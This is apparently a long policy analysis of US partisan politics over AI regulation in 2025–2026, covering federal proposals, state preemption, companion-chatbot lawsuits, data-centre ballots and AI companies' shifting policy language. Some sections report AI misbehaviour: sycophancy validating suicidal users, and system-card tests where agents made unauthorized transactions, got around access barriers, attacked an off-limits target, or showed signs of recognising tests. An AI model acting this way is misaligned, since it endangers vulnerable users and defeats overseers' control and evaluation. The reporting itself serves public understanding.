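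SB 1047 fits poorly with the capture theory. Its $100 million threshold exempted small developers, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. If the theory were right, they should have welcomed a barrier against newcomers. A defender of the theory could reply that their leaders came to favor restraint more in 2026, when they had more to protect. Capture is a real danger in drafting the rules, and a good reason to keep thresholds high and auditors independent of the labs. But a company can profit from a true warning, so capture has no bearing on whether the technology is dangerous.

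### The race with China

Trump describes AI as a contest with one winner and no "second place". Representative Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, argues in more detail in *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026) that American leadership isn't guaranteed and depends on smart policy rather than government control. On this view, if advanced AI brings military and economic dominance, an American pause would let a government that American voters cannot influence build it first. Any danger from the technology would remain, and the United States would have less power to deal with it.

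Laffin (2026) takes this reasoning to a bleaker conclusion in *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to*. He accepts that the danger is real but thinks the country lacks the shared morality that regulation would need, so the realistic course is to beat China and pray that any catastrophes are small.

Trahan replies that SB 53 has been in force since January and California is still home to many of the world's top AI companies. That shows a state can have a disclosure law and still lead the industry, but it is little evidence about the effects of a pause, which would cause a much longer delay. Thune made the narrower claim that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming America's lead. Trump has also weakened his own argument by saying that the United States is "leading by a lot", since a country with a long lead can give up some of it to allow time for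 testing.

The United States and China have begun to cooperate a little, agreeing during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. A treaty binding both countries would answer the objection to slowing down alone, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything because America was ahead.

### Danger or remedy?

The four partisan triggers that Jacobson and colleagues found in state legislatures help show where the parties disagree. The choice of policy tool has the clearest effect. The main federal proposals of 2026 range from voluntary promises to prison terms, and Republican support disappears for the strictest ones.

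| Proposal | Main supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Trump and six companies | Voluntary controls, outside audits and board oversight |
| FRONTIER Act, summer version | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Safety and transparency requirements |
| Senate duty of care | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) in talks | Proof of precautions, government testing, possible blocking through courts, limits on state laws |
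| FRONTIER Act, planned update | Trahan (D) | Evaluators inside labs, reports of near misses, government power to pause models |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI, up to 20 years in prison |

The planned update to the FRONTIER Act will be a useful test of where Republicans and Democrats disagree. If Obernolte and other Republicans who accepted disclosure refuse to let the government pause a model, they differ from Democrats over which regulatory tool to use.

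The definition of the problem is changing too. A machine that disobeys its makers looks like a new problem, which helps explain why Hawley and Blumenthal could work together on it. Trump has tied it to older disputes by describing a conspiracy and by promising, in the UN speech covered in *Trump* (Clark, 2026), that "globalists" would never control the technology. Democrats are also widening the definition. Trahan says Americans expect more than protection from disaster, and lists liability and jobs among their concerns. Combining those subjects in one bill could repeat what happened to Biden's order.

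The people involved have made the partisan divide worse. Republican state legislators ranked private companies high among the groups to listen to, but the company most associated with the warnings is Anthropic, and Basu calls its chief executive, Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman". Obama's involvement could also put Republicans off, if they respond as they did to Democratic messages about climate science. This reaction isn't automatic, since Rogers credited Amodei with changing his mind.

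Catastrophic AI risk does not yet have a settled policy subsystem, the established policy field that a bill falls under. Trump treats AI as a matter of growth and rivalry with China, which makes regulation look like surrender. The Senate negotiators treated catastrophic risk more like product safety, with a duty of care and inspections, and found more common ground. They also had to deal with the existing fight over state laws, which has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is.

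Members of Congress disagree mostly about the remedy. Johnson, Thune, Hawley and Rogers all treated the risk as serious enough to discuss, but they differed from Democrats, and from each other, over what government should do. Trump is the main exception. He has denied the danger, though not consistently. He signed an accord on safety audits two weeks after calling the concerns a hoax, and in mid-October he said that the technology must not become "too super", according to RT's *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026).

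The president is only one exception, but he matters a great deal because voters hear him more than they hear Thune. Campbell and Kay's experiments also suggest that a dispute over remedies can turn into one over facts. Conservatives' worry about extinction has held steady since 2023. If it falls while Democrats in Congress promote federal powers to halt models, the public will divide further over the danger itself.

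## Children's chatbots, data centres and state laws: harms both parties took up

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have denied states that regulated AI a share of $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that state attorneys general and legislators from both parties, along with 17 Republican governors, had opposed the moratorium.

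Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, did the most to defeat the moratorium. She had agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version that spared some state laws protecting children online and some protecting musicians' voices and likenesses, which matter to her state's music industry. A day later she withdrew from the deal, saying that Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy before it stopped states from acting. She then joined Democrats in sponsoring the amendment to remove the moratorium. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, the remaining Republicans abandoned it too, except for Thom Tillis of North Carolina.

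Voters in both parties already favoured regulation. In a poll that Eichen and colleagues ran that April, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. Party had no significant effect after they accounted for ideology, age and other characteristics. But ideology and party overlap heavily, so this result doesn't mean that Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to want strict regulation.

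### Preemption after the vote

Republican leaders tried again with a defence bill and failed, so the administration turned to measures that didn't need Congress. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. It also asked officials to draft a national law that would override state rules, but told them to leave alone state laws on child safety and, apart from general permitting reforms, on data centres.

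Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Federal Trade Commission's July proposal on chatbots that avoid discriminatory answers would also let federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

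Congress has moved towards weaker preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave state protections for minors in place. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rule a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

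That would disappoint the technology industry, which wants one set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), that figure depends on the group's own assumptions, and most of it is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

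### Conservative opposition to preemption

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, campaigns against preemption and has polled voters about it repeatedly. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the institute's survey of almost 6,200 people, concentrated in five Republican states and Michigan. About 80% of the national sample wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 62% wanted states to be free to regulate AI.

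In an experiment within the survey, each respondent considered a candidate with a randomly assigned party and one position on AI, then said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make companies liable for harming children. Republicans in the states Trump won most heavily said they were less likely to vote for Republican candidates who supported preemption, while Republicans in Democratic states said they were more likely to.

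Toscano and Stone present this as a warning to Republican politicians. But Republicans may simply object more to preemption when it would override a Republican legislature than when it would override a Democratic one. Nationally, Republicans were close to neutral, so the poll is stronger evidence that conservatives support protecting children than that they oppose preemption. People's predictions about their own votes are also unreliable.

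### Children and companion chatbots

Companion chatbots imitate a friend or romantic partner. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked for months to one of the company's companion chatbots. A federal judge let the case proceed in May 2025, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

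In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November. In the cases that were settled, no court decided whether a chatbot caused the deaths, and suicide rarely has a single cause.

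Politicians from both parties responded within weeks of the Raine lawsuit. In September 2025, Garcia and Adam's father testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Hawley was already investigating Meta over internal guidelines that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The Republican-controlled Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test the effects of companion chatbots on young people.

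| Measure | Stage | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Signed March 2025 by a Republican governor | Makes mental health chatbots disclose that they are AI; restricts the sale of users' data |
| New York companion law | In force November 2025 | Requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion is not human |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025 by Durbin (D) and Hawley (R) | Would let people sue over AI systems as defective products |
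| California SB 243 | Signed October 2025 by a Democratic governor | Requires suicide-prevention procedures, break reminders for minors and limits on sexual content; lets injured users sue |
| GUARD Act | Introduced October 2025 by Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks |

The hardest disagreements have been over how strict the laws should be. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have allowed companion chatbots for minors only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that it would amount to a ban. Democrats had passed both bills, so this was a dispute within one party about remedies.

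### Data centres on the ballot

In November 2026 the industry lost 40 of 41 local votes on data centres, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial developments, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Some measures banned all data centres, and others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. A few were advisory. One in Wisconsin requires voters' approval for any development costing over $450 million.

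Ohio had 21 of the measures. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, reports that a ban in Trenton passed 80% to 20%. Two townships voted on zoning limits to preserve farmland. In Wilmington, four of the measures concerned rezoning for a single project, so the 41 results were not all independent.

The places that voted were not typical either. According to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so opponents were already organized. But opposition is also widespread nationally. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that seven in ten adults oppose building an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all adults strongly oppose it.

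Opposition to data centres comes from quite different groups. Mahoney traces part of it to Black-led environmental groups in Memphis that challenged pollution from an xAI facility. Route Fifty's *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide* (2025) describes a Virginia residents' group that formed a coalition with the Sierra Club and a national parks association. Fortune (2026) reports a Republican-led bill in South Carolina to restrict tax incentives for data centres. Gage describes the fight over data centres as the one in which left-wing and right-wing populists both oppose the technology investors.

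Republicans and Democrats don't need to agree about AI to oppose the same data centre. Grist attributes the opposition to recurring local grievances, including electricity bills, water, noise, land and tax breaks. Neighbours from both parties pay the same electricity rates and hear the same cooling fans. They can judge a proposed site with less guidance from party leaders. Most of the benefits of the computing go to people elsewhere, so neither party's voters have much reason to defend the project.

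Opinion about data centres in general may still be sorting by party. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, report that attitudes became more negative and more politically divided in the first half of 2026. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, Democrats strongly opposed candidates who would speed up power plants for data centres, while Republicans were mixed. Yet PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presents a September poll on AI's environmental effects as evidence of agreement between the parties.

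These findings are compatible if party matters more when people judge an industry than when they judge a building site. Trenton is in a county that Trump won easily in 2024, so a ban could hardly have reached 80% there without many Republican votes. A national poll question isn't about a particular site, and people may answer it partly by thinking of Trump's support for the industry. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, found many people unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them, so party leaders still have many voters to influence. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown gave voters a partisan cue by calling his Republican opponent for the Senate "the face of data centers".

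The next vote in Ohio may be statewide. *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reports that campaigners want a constitutional amendment in 2027, but high turnout has made their task harder because Ohio bases the number of signatures they need on votes in the last election for governor.

### Why party lines are weak

Chatbots' harm to children and the local costs of data centres both have identifiable victims, such as a bereaved parent or a neighbour with a higher bill. Neither issue began as a partisan dispute, and the remedies, mainly lawsuits and local planning decisions, are not tied to one party. Jacobson and colleagues' four partisan triggers, which concern the problem's definition, the policy tool, the people involved and the established policy field, explain some parts of this pattern better than others.

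The type of policy best explains why both parties took up these harms. A parent's right to sue and a town's right to refuse a building don't require a new federal agency. Liability may also win support from both parties for harms that have started to divide them. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, 70% of voters wanted major penalties for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. The second case is close to what alignment researchers fear, though the question didn't cover preventive testing or a pause.

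An explanation based on how the problem is defined fits the children's cases, because a machine that poses as a child's friend is new. It fits data centres less well. Mahoney describes them as part of an old struggle against environmental racism, which should drive Republicans away. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), a Fox Business article, instead emphasizes electricity costs, local control and land use. Campaigners could use either description in their own towns, which would be harder for a single national campaign.

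Industry opposition has mostly not divided the parties on these subjects, though it did over Colorado's insurance law. Republicans may find parents and neighbours more persuasive than the civil rights groups that supported that law. An issue's policy field gives the clearest warning of whether it will become partisan. Child protection has support in both parties, but energy and the environment became partisan long ago, so data centres are more likely to become a partisan issue if the argument moves from local sites to national energy policy.

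### Research on sycophancy and vulnerable users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. It can endanger suicidal or delusional users, because the model may validate the thoughts that put them at risk. Alignment researchers were studying it well before politicians took an interest. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested. They also explained that training can teach a model to agree with users, because developers reward it for answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

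A failed product update made the problem much more prominent. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had limited sycophancy. Some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted its favourable user data. It promised to add such a test four months before the Raine lawsuit, so neither that case nor the Senate hearing can explain the decision.

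Outside researchers then measured the effect on users. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep some sycophancy.

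Research on how chatbots handle mental health crises also began before the main political reaction. McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots handled the most and least dangerous questions fairly well but were inconsistent on those in between. The study came out on the day the Raines sued, so the researchers must have started earlier. The National Institute of Mental Health, a federal agency, funded it in a year when the government was cancelling grants for research on misinformation.

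Lawsuits and political pressure more clearly influenced what companies did next. On the day the Raine lawsuit was filed, OpenAI said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in crisis had led it to describe its safeguards sooner than planned. On the day of the Senate hearing, it announced a system for estimating users' ages. The day after senators introduced the GUARD Act, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, citing questions from regulators among its reasons.

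Two months after the lawsuit, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then reported. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve the model's responses. On its own test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

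The lawsuits probably explain the timing of the research and some of its funding better than they explain the research question, which came from earlier alignment work and the companies' own products. They also give a company a strong legal reason to test how its model answers a suicidal teenager, but much less reason to test whether it flatters an adult into a bad business decision, even if the same training causes both failures.

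## How AI companies changed what they say

In June 2023 OpenAI told the US government that it supported licences for developers of the most capable AI models. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration for protection from state laws on the safety of those models. By June 2026 it supported several state safety laws and wanted Congress to make federal testing compulsory.

### OpenAI's policy language

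OpenAI took these positions in documents for different audiences. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) answered a Biden administration agency's questions about holding AI developers accountable. OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House, which had asked for ideas for Trump's AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda on its website five months before the midterm elections.

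| Subject | June 2023 | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main theme | Accountability | Freedom and American leadership | Safety first, then jobs, education and energy |
| Rules for the most capable models | Registration and licences | Voluntary partnership with the government | Compulsory federal testing |
| State safety laws | Not discussed | Wants federal protection from them | Supports those in California, New York and Illinois until a federal law replaces them |
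| Competition with China | Not discussed | Discussed throughout | Not discussed |
| Discrimination by AI | Not discussed | Not discussed | No section |

OpenAI's March 2025 submission opens with a quotation from Trump's order on sustaining America's "global dominance". OpenAI called its proposals "freedom-focused", describing relief from state laws as the freedom to innovate and permission to train models on copyrighted work as the freedom to learn. Fortune (2025) contrasted the request for relief with the many times OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for regulation. In another submission that October, OpenAI (2025) praised Trump's plan for recognizing how critical AI is to America's national interests.

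Part of the contrast comes from the questions OpenAI was answering. Biden's officials asked about accountability, and Trump's asked how to keep America ahead. But OpenAI also changed what it wanted. It could still have argued for licensing in patriotic language, but in 2025 it asked for a voluntary scheme instead.

The language of fairness was never in these documents, so its absence is not a change. In 2023, OpenAI wrote about hateful content and fair competition between companies, but not about discrimination.

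The return to safety in 2026 is harder to explain as flattery of the administration, since Trump was still president. A less generous explanation in Tech Policy Press compares OpenAI's 2026 "industrial policy" with SB 1047, the California bill that the company had lobbied Governor Newsom to veto. Both include audits and incident reports. An objection to state regulation could explain why OpenAI opposed the bill and still wants federal preemption, but not why it now supports state laws in the meantime. By June 2026, California and New York had already passed such laws, so OpenAI gave up less by supporting them than it would have in 2024.

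OpenAI also began to present itself as outside the party dispute. *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company's head of global affairs urged candidates of both parties to stop calling themselves accelerationists or doomers. OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that AI policy should not become "just another front in partisan politics", though its president was helping to fund a super PAC in a personal capacity.

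### Wording that other companies removed

Google and Anthropic also responded to the White House in March 2025, according to Just Security. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. A month earlier, it had removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and said that democracies should lead in developing the technology. Anthropic also appealed to national security, but mostly to argue for policies it already wanted, such as government testing of models and tighter controls on chip exports.

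In March 2025 an outside group noticed that Anthropic had also taken down a web page listing commitments it had made under Biden, including research on bias and discrimination. Anthropic said it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how its work matched them.

Meta changed what it meant by bias. When it released its Llama 2 model in 2023, it published measurements of how the model's tone varied with the gender, race or religion of the people it described. When it announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the well-known problem was that leading models "historically have leaned left". Elon Musk had no need to change his language, because he was already complaining that rivals trained their chatbots to be politically correct when he founded xAI in 2023.

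Changes to safety frameworks, in which companies list the dangers they will test for before releasing a model, have been more mixed. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks under its framework, saying it would deal with the problem through its usage rules instead. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies faced the same administration but moved in opposite directions on closely related harms, so pressure from Washington can't fully explain either decision.

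### Two system cards compared

A system card is a report that OpenAI publishes with a new model, describing the model's risks and test results. The March 2023 card for GPT-4 has 12 sections on risks. The first nine chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cover the model's ordinary behaviour, and the tenth begins the assessment of its most dangerous capabilities.

| Harm | GPT-4 card, 2023 | GPT-6 Astra card, 2026, chapters 1–9 |
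|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | Section with scores | Chapter with scores |
| Self-harm | Examples within a section on harmful content | Several scored tests, some using long simulated conversations |
| Users under 18 | No section | Section with scores in six categories |
| Discrimination | Section with examples but no overall score | No heading |
| Disinformation | Section with examples | No heading |
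| Privacy | Section without scores | No heading, but a test of whether agents leak data |
| Effects on jobs | Section without test results | No heading |
| Acting outside instructions | Short section on early tests by an outside group | At least nine scored tests |

The largest change is in the space given to alignment. In the contents list for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, the chapters on alignment and on monitoring the model's reasoning run from page 20 to page 70, while the chapter on factual errors takes up about a page.

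Many of the new tests concern agents, which OpenAI did not sell in early 2023. In one test, a model has to complete office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without an added policy on when to ask for approval, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, compared with 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra. In another, OpenAI measured how often models tried to get around a barrier such as an access restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 64% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 19%.

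OpenAI wrote one of the tests in response to a failure involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Difficult hacking exercises had been central to that incident. For the test, OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest exercises of this kind and planted an easier target, which the models were not supposed to attack, in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, though OpenAI warns that this is limited evidence about how it would behave elsewhere.

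The missing heading on discrimination is harder to interpret. OpenAI had few numbers on discrimination to remove, since the GPT-4 card offered what it called qualitative evidence of bias. In June 2023 the company gave erotic content, hateful content and self-harm as examples of what its automated tests covered. A scored test for stereotypes appeared in the GPT-5 card in August 2025, seven months after Trump took office and two weeks after his order on "woke AI". That timing makes it less likely that OpenAI was removing work on discrimination to please the administration.

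OpenAI may also have retired the stereotype test for a technical reason. It replaces tests when models score close to the maximum, and in the GPT-6 Astra card it says it dropped two tests of malicious instructions for that reason. The company can also test for discrimination without giving the results their own heading, and it published its test of political slant separately. The cards therefore show that discrimination became less prominent, but not whether OpenAI studies it less.

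OpenAI's system cards give evidence that its testing did not change with its political language. The GPT-5 card reported tests of deception and sycophancy, and it came out between the company's two 2025 submissions to the White House, when its public language focused least on safety. Someone who read only the submissions would not have learned of these tests.

More testing doesn't necessarily make models safer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, moved the assessment of biological, cyber and self-improvement dangers towards the front. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. He takes the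 similar scores as a sign of decline because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

### Anthropic and the Trump administration

Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration became public in October 2025, after the company's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI. David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

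Dario Amodei replied a week later in the administration's own terms, with a statement on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership. He listed points of agreement with Trump, including a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and said Anthropic refused to sell to companies controlled from China. He still defended California's SB 53, the policy Sacks objected to, by pointing out that it exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less politically biased than most rivals.

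In his next essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) put some distance between Anthropic and other people who warn about AI. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. In his view, they talked about risk in a quasi-religious way and demanded extreme action without enough evidence, which made a backlash inevitable.

A more serious dispute followed in February 2026 over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for any lawful purpose. Pentagon officials argued that a private company should not decide how the military operates. According to Axios, Anthropic infuriated the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.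 Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. By 29 September, relations had recovered enough for the company to sign Trump's White House accord on self-policing.

By June 2026, Anthropic was asking for stronger regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that month, Amodei explained that the company had supported transparency laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He said the evidence had since become undeniable, and his main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability alarmed governments and banks. He now wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The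 government would be able to block a model that failed, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic had reason to want those protections after its treatment that spring.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and asked for an industry-wide slowdown so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them, including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

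Amodei's critics come from both sides. Basu reports that Trump's allies in the technology industry repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Sacks fears that Anthropic will get the regulation it wants. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and has described a potential market of $30 trillion. He fears that regulation will leave too much to Anthropic, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and wants society to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

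A leak in October gave Karpf's side some support. Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there. It also looks weaker than Amodei's proposal in June:

| Question | Amodei's essay, June 2026 | Leaked bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test models? | A government agency, or private groups that the government authorizes and inspects | Evaluators who need no licence |
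| When may the government block a model? | When it finds an unacceptable risk, in light of an outside assessment | When it proves an imminent catastrophic risk in court |

The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. Amodei had asked in June for safeguards against arbitrary decisions, and requiring the government to go to court is one such safeguard. But proving that a catastrophe is imminent is much harder than showing an unacceptable risk, and a government might not be able to do so until it is too late.

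### Company reputations by party

Voters have divided along party lines more over some of these companies than others. OpenAI's partisan gap in the Axios Harris ranking had grown to 12 points by 2026, and the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, and the company ranked 15th overall, compared with 68th for OpenAI. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios that every AI firm in the group except Anthropic had shifted to the right.

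OpenAI's submissions probably did not cause its gap, since few voters read them. Altman's White House announcement of a huge data centre project, the day after Trump's inauguration, was far more visible. The wider gap at companies with very different messages also suggests that voters were reacting to the industry's closeness to Trump, or to AI in general.

The 1-point gap between Democrats' and Republicans' views of Anthropic is more surprising, because the company's defiance of a Republican president over surveillance and weapons might have made Democrats like it more and Republicans like it less. The small gap suggests either that voters had not followed the dispute or that it had little effect on either party. It also shows that a company can disagree openly with an administration without becoming a partisan brand, at least for a while.

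### Why the language changed

AI companies' wish for government contracts explains their language in 2025 fairly well. In the submission that praised freedom, OpenAI also asked for quicker security approval, faster clearances and new ways for agencies to buy its models. That summer the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. But Anthropic, which had adopted some of the administration's language, later risked its government business over two safeguards, so the wish for contracts has limits.

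Customer demand is a better explanation for the tests. A business won't give an agent access to its bank account if the agent makes purchases nobody approved, so reducing unauthorized transactions helps OpenAI sell its product. Parents and schools want protection for teenagers, and the lawsuits over suicides gave companies a legal reason to provide it. Discrimination should worry customers too, particularly employers who use AI in hiring, so it is harder to find a commercial explanation for why the GPT-6 Astra card gives it little attention.

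The explanation that companies were responding to new evidence from incidents fits the changes of 2026 best. OpenAI designed a test around the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei cited the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview as a reason to move from transparency to binding rules. Incidents can't explain why companies began to emphasize freedom and American leadership in early 2025, when models were becoming more capable and nothing had made them look safer.

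Politics affected even companies whose beliefs seem to have been steady. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise in its safety framework to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready, partly, it said, because the political climate favoured competitiveness and growth. In both cases the company described the danger much as before but asked less of governments or of itself.

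Sincere belief is hardest to test from documents, because an executive who fears AI and one who only finds it useful to say so could publish the same essay. Actions that could hurt a company's business are better evidence. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon put contracts at risk, and its training delay gives rivals a little time to catch up. Neither proves that the company is right about the danger, and a six-week pause is a small sacrifice for a company about to sell shares. Still, both actions are hard to explain as attempts to please the Trump administration.

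## Who pays for the research and which failures it studies

In November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test the most advanced AI models. Both remits included discrimination. By late 2026 both had changed their names and neither listed discrimination among the failures it tested, but both still worked on cyberattacks, weapons and misbehaving AI agents. Donors and AI companies pay for much of the other research on these problems.

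### What the institutes set out to do

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from Britain's technology department, gave four areas for early tests:

- help for malicious users, for example with cybercrime, chemical or biological weapons, or large disinformation campaigns
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and loss of trust in institutions
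- weaknesses in the safeguards that are supposed to prevent misuse
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, launched the UK's AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute also proposed tools for finding bias in training data.

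The American institute was part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) says the institute was concerned with risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. According to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies wanted Congress to make the institute permanent. Senator Ted Cruz, meanwhile, was a vocal critic of the Biden order on AI.

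Little of the early testing was about discrimination. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before release, concentrating on biology, hacking and software engineering. The British institute had done some work on discrimination, warning in February 2024 that image generators produced racially biased results. Dropping bias changed the institutes' stated purpose more than their staff's daily work.

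### Britain drops bias

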